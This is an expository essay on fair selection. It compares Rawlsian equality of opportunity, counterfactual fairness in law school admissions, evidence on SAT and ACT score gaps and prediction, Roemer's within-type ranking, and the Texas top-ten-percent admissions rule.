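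Ambition raises a similar problem even if selectors can measure it perfectly. Suppose half of the 300 talented commoners without training have never wanted to be warriors, because nobody they know has become one. The army now holds its lottery among the 350 youths who have both talent and ambition, and each has a 57% chance of a post. This satisfies the principle, since youths with equal talent and ambition have equal prospects, but 57% of talented warrior-born youths get posts, compared with 36% of talented commoners. The army could ignore ambition and offer posts to all the talented, but some would refuse or leave. Recruiting in places where few people apply would do more good.

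Khan and colleagues think some influence of this kind is acceptable. They see nothing wrong with acrobats raising acrobats or farmers raising farmers, but they think it is unfair when background helps or hinders people in almost every career. This is a reasonable limit on the objection, but applying it requires looking at many careers together, which a single selector cannot do.

Luck egalitarians object to rewarding talent at all. The 500 untalented youths have no chance of a post in the lottery, and they did nothing to deserve this. Jain and colleagues imagine a warrior society that places every child in an academy from birth, and point out that children with other gifts could still complain. Liu and colleagues answer for Rawls that talent matters because everyone is better off when people have reasons to develop and use their abilities, not because the talented deserve more. A lottery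 among all 1,000 youths would on average choose 100 without talent, and no amount of training could make them fit to fight. This argument justifies giving talented people the posts, but not all of the society's good food and housing. Rawls leaves the separate question of how much winners should receive to the difference principle.

Finally, one fair decision doesn't make people's life chances fair. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a vague relationship to what happens to people. Even if the army trains everyone it selects in the lottery, 180 talented commoners remain untrained and enter the next competition with the same disadvantage as before. According to *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021), offsetting the effects of family origin would require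 massive redistribution.

Buijsman accepts that Rawls was writing about whole societies but doesn't think this exempts companies from Rawls's principles. He argues that employers and banks help determine how a society is structured, so a society can't follow those principles if only its government does. He would apply fair equality of opportunity to education and jobs, and judge most other decisions by their effect on the welfare of the worst off.

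His example from lending shows why selectors must consider what happens to people after they are selected. In a study by Zou and Khern-am nuai, a model adjusted for fairness approved 12,494 mortgage applications from Black applicants instead of 4,722. The average loan fell by 36%, and the model's overall rate of approving people who should have been refused rose by 362%. The study did not report how many of the new Black borrowers would default, but Buijsman thinks it plausible that Black applicants ended up worse off on balance. Like the untrained recruits, some of them would have been selected without the means to succeed.

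## Law school admissions: asking what a person's score would have been

Selecting people by talent and ambition requires an estimate of both that is free of the effects of social origin, and a causal model is one way to construct it. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask how an applicant's record would have looked had the applicant belonged to another group. They define a prediction as fair if it would have been the same in that case. Their main example is a law school that wants to predict applicants' first-year grades from their college grades and Law School Admission Test (LSAT) scores, without letting race or sex affect the prediction.

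A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every record x, every outcome y and any two groups a and a′,

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

The expression A←a′ means that the causal model sets the person's group to a′ and computes the consequences. Both sides of the equation concern the same person, who actually belongs to group a and has record x.

### One applicant, step by step

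A causal graph is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In Kusner and colleagues' graph, race, sex and an unobserved trait they call "knowledge" (K) each affect college grades, LSAT scores and first-year grades. No arrow runs from race or sex to K, so they are assuming that K has the same distribution in every group.

This simplified version uses invented numbers and no random noise. Half the applicants belong to a disadvantaged group (A = 1) and half do not (A = 0). In both groups, K has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

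- College grade average = 3.0 + 0.3K − 0.3A
- Test score = 36 + 4K − 4A
- First-year grade = 70 + 5K − 3A

Rosa belongs to group 1 and has a college average of 3.0 and a test score of 36. The method has three steps:

1. Infer the trait ("abduction"). With A = 1, an average of 3.0 implies K = 1, and so does a score of 36.
2. Change the group ("action"). Set A to 0 and keep K at 1.
3. Recompute ("prediction"). Rosa would have had an average of 3.3 and a score of 40. Give this record to the predictor and see whether its answer changes.

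Tom belongs to group 0 and has the same grades and score as Rosa, which for him imply K = 0.

| | Rosa | Rosa, had she belonged to group 0 | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| College average and test score | 3.0 and 36 | 3.3 and 40 | 3.0 and 36 |
| K | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction from grades and test score only | 70.8 | 75.4 | 70.8 |
| Prediction from grades, test score and group | 72 | 75 | 70 |
| Prediction from K only | 73.5 | 73.5 | 68.5 |

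Only the last predictor is counterfactually fair. The first ignores group membership, but it fails because it takes Rosa's scores at face value. The second ranks Rosa above Tom but still lowers her prediction by three points because of her group. Predicting from K alone removes that penalty but is less accurate. If the equations are right, Rosa will get 72 and Tom 70, so this prediction is 1.5 points too high for her and 1.5 too low for him.

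Real scores contain noise, so a student's grades and LSAT score will not imply exactly the same K, and a computer has to estimate a range of likely values. Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to build a fair predictor, each requiring stronger assumptions than the last. Level 1 uses only facts that race and sex do not influence, and the law school data contain none. Level 2 estimates K as above. Level 3 predicts each student's college grades and LSAT score from race and sex, and keeps only the difference between the actual and predicted results.

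### The data and the loss of accuracy

Kusner and colleagues used a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They trained four models on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest.

| Model | What it uses | Typical error (root mean squared) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | College grades, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | College grades and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair K (Level 2) | The estimate of K | 0.929 |
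| Fair Add (Level 3) | The differences left after allowing for race and sex | 0.918 |

Fair K's error was 6% higher than the full model's, and Fair Add's was 5% higher. The full model was not very accurate to begin with, which limited how much accuracy the other two could lose. Silva (2024), one of the method's inventors, defends it in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* and says that these data contain a lot of noise relative to signal.

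Kusner and colleagues also generated artificial students from their Level 2 model, changed their race or sex, and compared the predictions. Changing race shifted the full model's predictions and, to a lesser extent, the unaware model's. Changing sex barely shifted the predictions, because sex had almost no effect on college grades or the LSAT in the fitted model. This check assumes the causal model is true, so it can show that a predictor violates the criterion under that model, but not that the model describes real students.

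### Why the criterion looks closer to substantive equality

A selector using equalized odds takes the label as the standard of who deserves what, but one using counterfactual fairness can reject a label that group membership has influenced. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a borrower who defaults after a prejudiced employer refuses to hire them. Under counterfactual fairness, the bank cannot base its decision on default as it stands, even though default is the outcome it cares about and is accurately recorded. The bank must instead predict from causes of default that the borrower's group does not affect.

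The criterion also addresses disadvantages that arise before people apply. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of girls who face barriers in early education and therefore score lower on entrance exams. A university that follows the criterion gives each woman the chance of admission she would have had as a man, which corrects for those barriers as far as the assumed causal graph represents them.

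Counterfactual fairness also resembles Rawls's principle mathematically. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) proves that, under its causal model, counterfactual fairness is the same as demographic parity among people who share an inferred trait, V. The economists' formula for fair equality of opportunity has the same form, with talent and ambition in place of V.

Kusner and colleagues add that their approach makes the conflict between calibration and equal error rates irrelevant, because it replaces the label with a target that has the same distribution in every group. But the conflict remains for anyone who cares about the original label. A law school probably does, because it has to teach these students.

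The word "knowledge" is misleading because most people don't use it for a trait that race cannot affect. The same three equations can also describe a case where the test is perfectly accurate and Rosa's school taught her less. In that case she knows K − A, and K is what she would have known with Tom's schooling. Alternatively, the test might be biased and Rosa might know more than Tom. Counterfactual fairness gives her 73.5 in both cases. Formal equality would correct her score only if the test were biased, so counterfactual fairness goes beyond it in the schooling case, which is where formal and substantive equality disagree.

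Castro disagrees in *Just Machines*, arguing that counterfactual fairness, like calibration and equal error rates, captures only "formal fairness", the equal and impartial application of rules. This criticism seems too harsh, since the method gives two people with identical files different scores because of their histories. It is stronger if a law school accounts for race and sex but ignores every other disadvantage.

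### Two cases that separate the criterion from the ideal

In *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, Castro, O'Brien and Schwan use two invented cases to test counterfactual fairness against substantive equality. They define substantive equality as open competition on merit plus "sufficient opportunity" for everyone to develop the qualifications.

In the first case, a law school's applicants were assigned at random to two racially integrated schools (colleges, in another version). One school offers good pre-law courses and the other offers none. The law school admits people who passed such a course. Changing an applicant's race would not change which school they went to, so the criterion is satisfied, but half the applicants never had the opportunity to take the course.

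The second case is an internship that requires fluent Spanish. Every student had to take a language class and could have chosen Spanish. Many Hispanic students speak it at home and would pass the employer's test without the class. A Hispanic student who took another language and passed might have failed if she had not been Hispanic, so the test violates counterfactual fairness. Castro and colleagues think the test meets the substantive ideal, because everyone had the opportunity to learn Spanish.

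They conclude that none of the criteria they examine is necessary or sufficient for the ideal they pair it with. For each of four pairs, they give one case that meets the criterion but not the ideal, and one that does the reverse.

| Criterion and ideal | Criterion met, ideal not met | Ideal met, criterion not met |
|---|---|---|
| Blindness and formal equality | An entrance test takes place on a minority's religious holiday | An employer raises the scores of a group that the test underrates |
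| Equalized odds and formal equality | The same test, which is perfectly accurate for the few members of the minority who sit it | A good test recognises more of the qualified people in a group that other employers reject |
| Counterfactual fairness and substantive equality | The pre-law course | The Spanish test |
| Counterfactual fairness and luck egalitarianism | An insurer rejects a careful business owner who is about to make one foolish decision, and accepts a reckless one who is not | A hospital gives two patients one dose each because this does the most good overall |

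One coherent counterexample, even an invented one, is enough to refute the claim that a criterion always secures an ideal, so the cases support the result as stated. Castro and colleagues go further and say that none of the three criteria always matches any of the three ideals. That claim covers nine pairs, and they tested four. Invented cases also cannot show how often mismatches occur in practice, which a university choosing a criterion would want to know.

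The verdicts also depend on how the ideal is defined. The Spanish test gives everyone sufficient opportunity but does not meet Rawls's stricter principle. Among students too unambitious to choose Spanish, Hispanic students pass anyway and others fail, so people with equal talent and ambition have different prospects because of their origin. The pre-law case is debatable for a similar reason. If chance alone decided which school each student attended, social origin made no difference. The case is a stronger objection if family money or address decided.

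A defender of counterfactual fairness could also add the applicant's school to the list of protected attributes, and the pre-law rule would then violate the criterion. Silva stresses that choosing the attributes is a value judgement left to the criterion's users. But Kusner and colleagues protected only race and sex, so their version allows the pre-law rule. In their model, K absorbs every influence on a student's scores that is unrelated to race and sex. A student whose parents paid for a tutor will appear to have a higher K than an equally talented student of the same race and sex whose parents could not afford one. This problem arises in ordinary circumstances, and it is more damaging than either invented case.

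### What the data cannot confirm

Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that the equations behind a counterfactual are "in general unfalsifiable", even after experiments on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations. They treat the untestable parts of a model as conjectures to revise as new data arrive.

The equations imply that belonging to group 1 lowers every member's score by exactly four points. Group 1 averages 32 and group 0 averages 36, both with a standard deviation of four. Rosa scored 36, one standard deviation above her group's average, so according to the equations she would have scored 40 in group 0. But the group averages could be the same if some members lost ten points and others lost none. Let ρ be the correlation between the score each person would get in one group and the score they would get in the other. In the equations, ρ = 1. If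 ρ were 0.5, people in group 1 with Rosa's score would on average have scored 38 in group 0. Nobody can measure ρ, because nobody takes the test as a member of both groups.

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, point out that the usual causal models treat group membership as if a randomised trial had assigned it. These models imply that if the men who applied to law school had been born female, they would have looked just like the women who applied. But in the 1950s, most such men would probably not have gone to college if born female. This is a problem for the law school data because law students are a selected group. Fawkes and colleagues show that selection can make the assumption of random assignment false among students even where it is true of the whole population.

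Suppose, in the example above, that only people who score at least 36 apply. Group 0 applicants then have a K of at least 0, and about 0.80 on average. Group 1 applicants need a K of at least 1 and average about 1.53. Because belonging to group 1 lowers a person's score by as much as one unit of K, they score like group 0 applicants with an average K of 0.53. The groups therefore appear to differ by only 0.27 units instead of 1. A model that learned from applicants alone, and assumed that K had the same distribution in both groups, would correct Rosa's score by only about a quarter of the right amount.

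Fawkes and colleagues make a similar point about a disability that halves the time a person can study. Someone who applies to law school despite this disability is probably exceptional, but the usual model treats them as an average applicant without it. Silva replies that a counterfactually fair predictor need not do this. Suppose the disability never raises anyone's score, and two applicants, one of them disabled, have the same score. Without the disability, the disabled applicant would have scored at least as high as the other, so a sensible predictor will rank that applicant at least as high. This is correct, and Rosa still ranks above Tom in the example. But the reply guarantees only the order of the two applicants, not the size of the correction, and Silva agrees that selection is a serious problem.

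Several papers try to work with uncertain causal models. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes audits that change each person's group and count how many rejections become acceptances and vice versa. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) has a language model rewrite health records as if the patient belonged to another group, then checks whether the changes are consistent with a causal graph that another algorithm has inferred from the data. No expert has to draw the graph, but the paper does not treat agreement with an inferred graph as evidence of exact causal effects.

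*Implementing Causal Perception* (Álvarez, 2026) treats disagreement between causal models as part of the problem. Two parties can apply the same criterion to the same predictor and reach different verdicts because their causal models differ. A university might therefore be able to show that an admissions rule is fair, and an applicant that it is unfair, each using a model that fits the data.

### Whether anyone can switch race

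The second step of the method sets a person's race to another value. Some critics object that nobody can do this to a real person. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) describes a more fundamental objection from the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann. If race is a social construct, made up partly of how a society treats people's names, neighbourhoods and schools, it is unclear what it would mean to change race and nothing else.

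Critics argue that causal models cannot represent racial discrimination, an objection that *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) calls the modularity problem. A variable in a causal model must be separable from the others, so that a modeller can change it alone and trace the effects. If a modeller changes an applicant's race from Black to white but keeps the name Jamal and a degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution, the name and the degree no longer have the same social meaning, so race has not been changed alone.

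Defenders of causal models have several answers. In one experiment, researchers sent employers CVs with randomly assigned names, and CVs with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Some philosophers and statisticians say that the cause in such experiments is the perception of race or a signal of it, while others say that it is one of the things that make up race. Kusner and colleagues treat a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each possible on its own but impossible to make all at once. They consider it counterproductive to deny that race can be a cause. Silva more bluntly quotes another statistician's remark that many who deny it have worked for a testing company with an interest in denying it, which is a reason to be suspicious of them but doesn't show that they are wrong.

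Mossé and colleagues suggest treating race as a more abstract description of lower-level facts. If a bird pecks at anything red, we can say that it pecked at a crimson object because the object was red or because it was crimson, and both explanations can be correct. We can't change the object from red to blue without changing its shade, but its redness can still cause the pecking. Likewise, race can cause worse treatment even though we can't change a person's race without changing some of the facts that constitute it.

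This answers the claim that such models are impossible, but someone still has to decide which lower-level facts to change, as Mossé and colleagues accept. Whether the blind predictor passes in Rosa's case depends on that choice. It passes if changing her group means changing only the name on her file, because her scores stay the same. It fails if the change also gives her the schooling typical of group 0. The first version tests for discrimination by the law school, which concerns formal equality. The second also takes account of her earlier opportunities, which matter for the substantive ideal. So the dispute over race as a cause is partly about which ideal the test should serve.

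Another option is to use a criterion that doesn't involve imagining a change of race. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) applies such a criterion to the same law school data and finds that it can lead to a different choice of model than Kusner and colleagues' criterion does.

### How far the criterion differs from demographic parity

After all this modelling, the results may differ little from those of a quota. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, prove that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity whenever the unobserved trait is independent of group. Averaging over everyone in a group shows why:

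1. Counterfactual fairness means that group 1's predictions would be the same if all its members belonged to group 0.
2. Because the trait has the same distribution in both groups, group 1's members would then look, as a group, just like the real group 0.
3. So the two groups' real predictions have the same distribution, and any cut-off selects the same share of each.

In the example, the fair prediction is 68.5 + 5K, and K has the same distribution in both groups.

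Rosenblatt and Witter also argue for the converse, that any predictor satisfying demographic parity is counterfactually fair under some causal model. They construct that model by defining the predictor's output as the unobserved trait and assuming that group membership does not affect it. Silva objects that labeling a number as a cause does not make it one. A law school that ranks applicants within their own group satisfies demographic parity for any value of ρ, but it satisfies counterfactual fairness only if ρ = 1, because otherwise some applicants would have ranked differently in the other group.

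Silva is right that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are not equivalent. Rosenblatt and Witter say they consider only cases in which the analyst is free to choose the causal model, but a criterion is a weak test if anyone can satisfy it by choosing a convenient model. Even so, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) reports the equivalence as an established result and cites it as a criticism of counterfactual fairness.

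The practical challenge is harder to dismiss. Rosenblatt and Witter repeated the law school experiment with two simple methods that convert a student's position within their own group into the same position among all students. These methods needed no causal model and had errors of 0.919 and 0.921, compared with 0.936 for Fair K. Fair Add had a lower error, 0.908, but its predictions clearly violated demographic parity. It subtracts the average effects of race and sex and assumes that what remains is independent of both, but the groups still differed after the subtraction. In a sample of 40 Black men, the simple methods kept the order in which an unrestricted model had ranked them, while Fair K changed it greatly. Rosenblatt and Witter consider a stable order more trustworthy. Silva replies that rankings from such noisy data are bound to be unstable, and that nobody has explained why a fair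 predictor should preserve an unfair one's ranking.

The basic version of counterfactual fairness therefore has the same weakness as the army's quota. The places given to a disadvantaged group may still go to its best-prepared members.

Other versions differ more from demographic parity. Silva notes that the implication can fail when the predictor uses facts that come before group membership in the causal order, or when the modeller permits some effects of group membership. The standard example of a permitted effect comes from the University of California, Berkeley. In the 1970s it admitted a smaller share of women than of men, largely because women applied to more competitive courses. Suppose one course admits 60% of its applicants and another admits 20%. If 75% of men and 25% of women apply to the first, and everyone else applies to the second, the university admits 50% of men and 30% of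 women, even though each course admits men and women at the same rate.

*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that the basic version of counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in a case like this, provided no hidden factor affects both sex and admission. By that standard, the university's admissions would be unfair. In their appendix, Kusner and colleagues describe a version in which the modeller can treat the choice of course as the applicant's own and count only the other effects of sex as unfair. Formal equality supports treating the choice this way. Under the substantive ideal, whether this is justified depends on why women chose the more competitive courses, since schools may have steered them away from the others. Modellers can use the causal graph to see where this question arises, but not to answer it.

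### Admitted, with the same obstacles ahead

Like the army's untrained recruits, people admitted because of a counterfactually fair prediction may still lack the means to succeed. Silva considers this a better criticism than most of the technical ones. A student whose disadvantages continue at law school may fail and lose time and money, and might have done better on a less demanding course. A business owner with prejudiced customers may be unable to repay a loan that the bank was right to grant by this criterion.

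Silva answers that such people are more likely to fail but not certain to. A selector can use an ordinary prediction to screen out people with no realistic chance of success, then rank the rest by the fair prediction. He also argues that institutions should bear more of the burden when someone fails. Governments or charities could cover part of a bank's losses on such loans, and universities could let struggling students transfer quickly to a course that better suits their circumstances.

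## University entrance tests as measures of talent

A selector who wants to reward talent needs a measure that depends less on upbringing than a person's present skills do. The best-studied possible measures are the two American university entrance tests, the SAT (scored from 400 to 1600) and the ACT (scored up to 36). Carl Brigham, the psychologist who designed the SAT, eventually decided that it didn't measure innate talent. According to *Should Selective College Admissions be Test-Optional?*, he was right, and scores reflect talent, family resources, school quality and much else. The scores could still be a useful proxy for talent if selectors could separate its effect from the others.

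### Scores and family background

The parts are hard to separate because scores rise steeply with parental income. Economists at Opportunity Insights, a research group based at Harvard, matched the scores of more than 5 million students with their parents' tax records. The students took the SAT or ACT in 2011, 2013 or 2015, according to the Harvard Graduate School of Education. Claire Cain Miller of the New York Times reported that more than a quarter of the children of the richest 1% scored at least 1300, compared with 5% of middle-class students. The Harvard Gazette's *New study finds wide gap in SAT/ACT test scores* (2023) reports that the richest children were 13 times as likely as low-income children to reach that score, which implies that only about 2% of low-income children did.

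Racial gaps are also large. In a national survey of people who were in eighth grade in 1988 and later went to a four-year college, white students averaged 57.1 on a maths test at about age 16 and Black students averaged 49.5. The standard deviation was 10, so the gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

Economists disagree about what such gaps mean. The Daily Bruin's *UC Regents hear research on standardized testing requirements, diversity* (2026) reports that two of them addressed the University of California's governing board in November 2026. Jesse Rothstein of Berkeley argued that the SAT gets its predictive power "by measuring student background" and makes that background look like merit. John Friedman of Brown, one of the economists who matched the scores with tax records, replied that the gaps reflect unequal schools and surroundings and "are not biases in the test itself".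 Both could be right, since a test can accurately record the effects of an unequal childhood.

### Predicting first-year grades

*Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) studied 14,620 students who entered some of the most selective American universities between 2017 and 2023. Test scores alone explained 19% of the variation in first-year grades, while high school grades alone explained 5%. Among students with similar backgrounds and high school grades, those who scored 100 points higher on the SAT had college grade averages about 0.1 higher on a four-point scale. A student with a high school average of 3.2 had a college average less than 0.1 lower than a similar student with a 4.0.

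Test scores may not predict success better than grades outside highly selective universities. A study of Chicago's public schools found that high school grades predicted graduation from college much better than ACT scores did. Its co-author Elaine Allensworth told The Brown Daily Herald that the study covered ordinary high school students before any college had selected them (*SAT, ACT scores more predictive of academic success at Ivy Plus schools*, 2024). Friedman and colleagues suggest that tests predict better at selective universities partly because so many applicants there have grades near the maximum. They also note that high school grades partly reflect attendance, which a test on a single day can't measure.

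Khan and colleagues (2022) say that the SAT overpredicts the university performance of students who can afford a lot of preparation and underpredicts that of students who can't. They use it as a real example of the faulty warrior test that Fishkin's "formal-plus" view would correct. Their evidence is a chart of SAT maths scores by race, but this only shows that the groups score differently. To show underprediction, they would need to find that disadvantaged students do better at university than other students with the same scores.

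Friedman and colleagues made this comparison. The table shows how students from four groups differed from all other students who also scored 1400 and were similar in their other recorded characteristics.

| Group | Difference in first-year grade average | Difference in share with any grade of C+ or lower |
|---|---|---|
| From less advantaged high schools | −0.03 (could be chance) | +1 point (could be chance) |
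| From low-income families | −0.04 | +6 points |
| First in the family to attend college | −0.07 | +5 points |
| From underrepresented racial and ethnic groups | −0.11 | +10 points |

The disadvantaged students did slightly worse than their scores predicted, which is the opposite of what Khan and colleagues claim. The scores somewhat overpredicted the grades of students from underrepresented groups, by 0.11, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. Friedman and colleagues conclude that the tests show "no calibration bias", but they mean only that scores do not underestimate disadvantaged students. Strict calibration also rules out overestimating them.

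Luck on test day can explain a little of this. Suppose two groups average 1200 and 1000, and nine-tenths of the variation in scores within each group reflects real preparation, while the rest is luck. The best estimate of a student's preparation is the group average plus nine-tenths of the distance between that average and the student's score. For two students who both score 1400, the estimate is 1380 for the one in the higher-scoring group and 1360 for the other. Even a test that favoured neither group would overpredict slightly for the lower-scoring group. But a 20-point difference corresponds to only about 0.02 in grades, far less than the largest gap in the table.

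A more serious complication is that the study covers only admitted students. A student admitted to an elite university with a low score must have had other strengths. Suppose that rich applicants usually had an outstanding academic achievement, while poor applicants had often overcome hardship. Among admitted students with the same score, the rich ones would then get better grades, even if the test underestimated poor applicants in general. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison works only if these other strengths are related to scores in the same way in every group.

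That condition is doubtful. Three of the same researchers, Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025), found in *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants from Disadvantaged Backgrounds* that elite institutions interpret scores in light of an applicant's background. The grades are therefore good evidence against serious underprediction among students at these universities, but weaker evidence about all actual and potential applicants.

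Predictions can also be accurate on average while their errors mostly favour one group, as with the army's scouts. *Who Gets the Benefit of the Doubt?* (2022) reports that models trained to predict future maths performance as accurately as possible can systematically fail Black, Hispanic and Native American students.

### Why predicting grades is not the same as measuring talent

University grades depend on schooling as well as talent, so a test can predict them perfectly without distinguishing the two. Suppose that a test score is the sum of points for talent and points for preparation, and that first-year grades depend only on this total. Ines and Jonah, the two applicants for the mathematics place, are equally talented. Dana went to Jonah's school.

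| | Talent | Preparation | Score | First-year grade average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 750 | 600 | 1350 | 3.45 |
| Jonah | 750 | 400 | 1150 | 3.25 |
| Dana | 950 | 400 | 1350 | 3.45 |

Ines and Dana have the same score and get the same grades, so a study like that of Friedman and colleagues would find no bias. Yet Dana is much more talented than Ines, and Jonah is as talented as Ines but scores 200 points lower. By the standard of the proposal to select by talent and ambition, the score is a biased estimate of talent because social origin affects both the score (the proxy) and the grades (the label).

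The data allow a partial check of Rothstein's claim that the SAT predicts by measuring background. Without controls for background, Friedman and colleagues found that a 100-point difference in SAT scores was associated with a difference of 0.166 in first-year grades. This fell to 0.105 when they controlled for race, sex, family income, the disadvantage of the high school and several other characteristics. More than a third of the test's predictive power therefore disappeared, although some of the controls, such as being a recruited athlete, are not really about disadvantage. Among students from the same high school, the difference in grades was still 0.099.

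Rothstein is therefore partly right about these universities, but most of the relationship remains. The remaining part is still not a pure measure of talent, because families with children at the same school can differ in how many books they own or whether they pay for a tutor.

Later results would be more informative than first-year grades. If four years of the same teaching removed the differences in preparation, Jonah would catch up with Ines, and Dana would overtake her. Friedman and colleagues measured only the first year, in which disadvantaged students showed no sign of doing better than other students with the same scores. This could mean that they had no more talent than those students, or that one year was too short to make up for twelve years of worse schooling. Family money and connections also help people after university, so careers are an imperfect measure of talent too.

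### Ranking people within groups

The economist John Roemer proposed a way to compare people's efforts without separating effort from circumstances in each individual case. His method has four steps:

1. Choose the circumstances for which people are not responsible, such as their parents' income or the school they attended.
2. Sort people into "types", so that everyone in a type has the same circumstances.
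3. Rank people within each type by what they have achieved.
4. Treat people with the same rank as having made the same effort, and choose a policy that gives them the same prospects whatever their type.

Heidari and colleagues write the last step as the economists' formula for Rawls's principle, with a person's rank within their type, π, in place of effort. F is again the share of people who get a benefit of u or less. For every rank and any two types c and c′,

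F(u | c, π) = F(u | c′, π)

Using people's rank within their type matters when circumstances affect how hard they try. In Roemer's view, if one type achieves less as a whole, that is a characteristic of the type, and no individual in it should be disadvantaged for it.

Suppose applicants from well-funded schools average 1200 on the SAT and an equal number from poorly funded schools average 1000, with a standard deviation of 150 in both groups. Ines, from a well-funded school, scored 1350, and Jonah, from a poorly funded one, scored 1150. Each is one standard deviation above their group's average, at about the group's 84th percentile. Marcus, also from a well-funded school, scored 1280.

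| | Score | Percentile within type | Admitted with one cut-off for everyone (1255) | Admitted if the top 20% of each type get in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1350 | 84th | Yes | Yes |
| Jonah | 1150 | 84th | No | Yes |
| Marcus | 1280 | 70th | Yes | No |

Both rules admit about a fifth of all applicants. The single cut-off admits 36% of the well-funded group and 4% of the poorly funded one. Roemer's rule admits 20% of each and puts Jonah ahead of Marcus, who scored 130 points more. It treats Ines and Jonah equally, as their equal talent warrants, because the difference between the group averages happens to equal the points Jonah lost through worse preparation.

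That result depends heavily on how the university divides students into types. Suppose half of the poorly funded schools teach advanced maths and their students average 1060, while students at the other half, which don't teach it, average 940. If the university treats these as two types, Jonah, whose school had no teacher for the advanced class, rises to the 94th percentile. A student with the same score from a school that taught the class falls to the 74th. The finer division is fairer to Jonah, but the method doesn't determine how fine the division should be. If every type contained one person, everyone would rank first and the ranking would be useless.

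Roemer would have each society decide democratically which circumstances count. This gives the choice some legitimacy, but it doesn't ensure that the resulting groups capture the disadvantages that matter most.

The method also assumes that differences between types in how hard people try come entirely from circumstances. In an example from Heidari and colleagues, years of education measure effort and sex is the type. Two women have five and three years of education, and two men have seven and five. The method ranks the woman with five years level with the man with seven and ahead of the man with five. This is reasonable if women faced barriers that men did not. If the women simply preferred to leave education earlier, the method credits them for work they chose not to do. The method can also give too little credit. If all members of a group work unusually hard to overcome their circumstances,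 they get no credit for the extra effort.

Luck egalitarians also object that a rank on the SAT reflects talent as well as effort, so the method neutralises native talent only if talent is one of the circumstances that define a type. Anyone who uses the same rank to pursue Rawls's principle must instead assume that talent and ambition are equally common in every type.

Ranks can mislead even when that assumption holds, because disadvantaged students are less likely to take the test. Suppose only the best 20% of students at poor schools and the best 70% at rich schools take it. A student in the top tenth of test-takers at the poor schools is in the top 2% of all students there, while a student in the top tenth at the rich schools is in the top 7%. Ranking students only against test-takers from the same kind of school would treat these two as equals.

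### The Texas top-ten-percent rule

Percentage plans apply a rough version of Roemer's method, treating each high school as a type and class rank as the measure of effort. Texas adopted the best-known plan in 1997, after a federal court had stopped its public universities from considering race. The plan guaranteed students in the top 10% of their class at a Texas public high school a place at any state public university, including the most prestigious, the University of Texas at Austin. A 2009 state law let the Austin campus limit automatic admissions, and the campus has since used a stricter threshold than the top 10%.

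*Winners and Losers?* (Black, Denning and Rothstein, 2022) compares two groups of students before and after the change. The "pulled in" group were in the top 10% at schools that had rarely sent anyone to Austin, and the "pushed out" group were just below the top 10% at schools that had sent many. A third group, whom the rule was unlikely to affect, showed how results were changing anyway. The older records didn't include class rank, so the study predicts it from courses, test scores and school characteristics. NBER's *Results of Texas's Experiment in Increasing College Diversity* (2020), which summarizes an earlier version, gives the sizes of the effects.

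| | Students pulled in | Students pushed out |
|---|---|---|
| Attending the University of Texas at Austin | +5.3 points | −3.7 points |
| Graduating from a four-year college in Texas | +3.7 points | No significant fall |
| Earnings about a decade after high school | Higher | No significant fall |

The effects look small because many students in each group would have made the same choice without the rule. Those who went to Austin because of it seem to have coped well. The share of pulled-in students graduating from Austin rose by 3.9 percentage points, which suggests roughly three in four of the additional students finished there. Black, Denning and Rothstein found that pulled-in students who enrolled at Austin graduated at about the same rate as the average student there. They are less sure about the gain in earnings, because that estimate depends more on their choice of statistical method.

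This is evidence against the idea that such students would have been better off at less demanding universities. It also suggests that students from disadvantaged schools benefit more from a place at a selective university. The researchers think that students from advantaged schools may have had parents, mentors and friends who protected them from the effects of losing a place. If so, the plan improved some people's life chances while doing little harm to others, a result that few of the criteria for a single decision would reveal.

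The Texas results don't show what happens when a university admits talented people who are badly prepared. The pulled-in students had higher test scores than the pushed-out students and had taken more advanced courses, so they resemble the trained commoners of the warrior society more than the untrained ones. A defender of formal equality could support admitting them because they were better qualified than the students they replaced.

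The rule also reached fewer schools than its supporters hoped. The Hechinger Report's *Texas Top 10 policy didn't expand number of high schools feeding students* describes an analysis of 20 years of data, which found that the rule did little for students at high schools without a tradition of sending students to the top two campuses. A guarantee of admission helps only students who apply. It also doesn't account for differences in wealth within a school, so in a poor district the guaranteed places may go to the wealthiest families.

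### Reading scores in context

Contextual admissions is a more flexible version of the same idea. Admissions officers compare an applicant's results with what is usual for someone from that school, neighbourhood or family, rather than ranking people by formula. A score of 1350 might count for much more from Dana than from Ines.

According to Sacerdote and colleagues, elite American universities take applicants' backgrounds into account more than people realise. Reporting their test scores made high-achieving applicants whose parents did not attend college 2.4 times as likely to be admitted. When submitting scores is optional, some disadvantaged applicants withhold scores that would have helped them. They may be comparing themselves with the average admitted student, without knowing that the university will consider their background.

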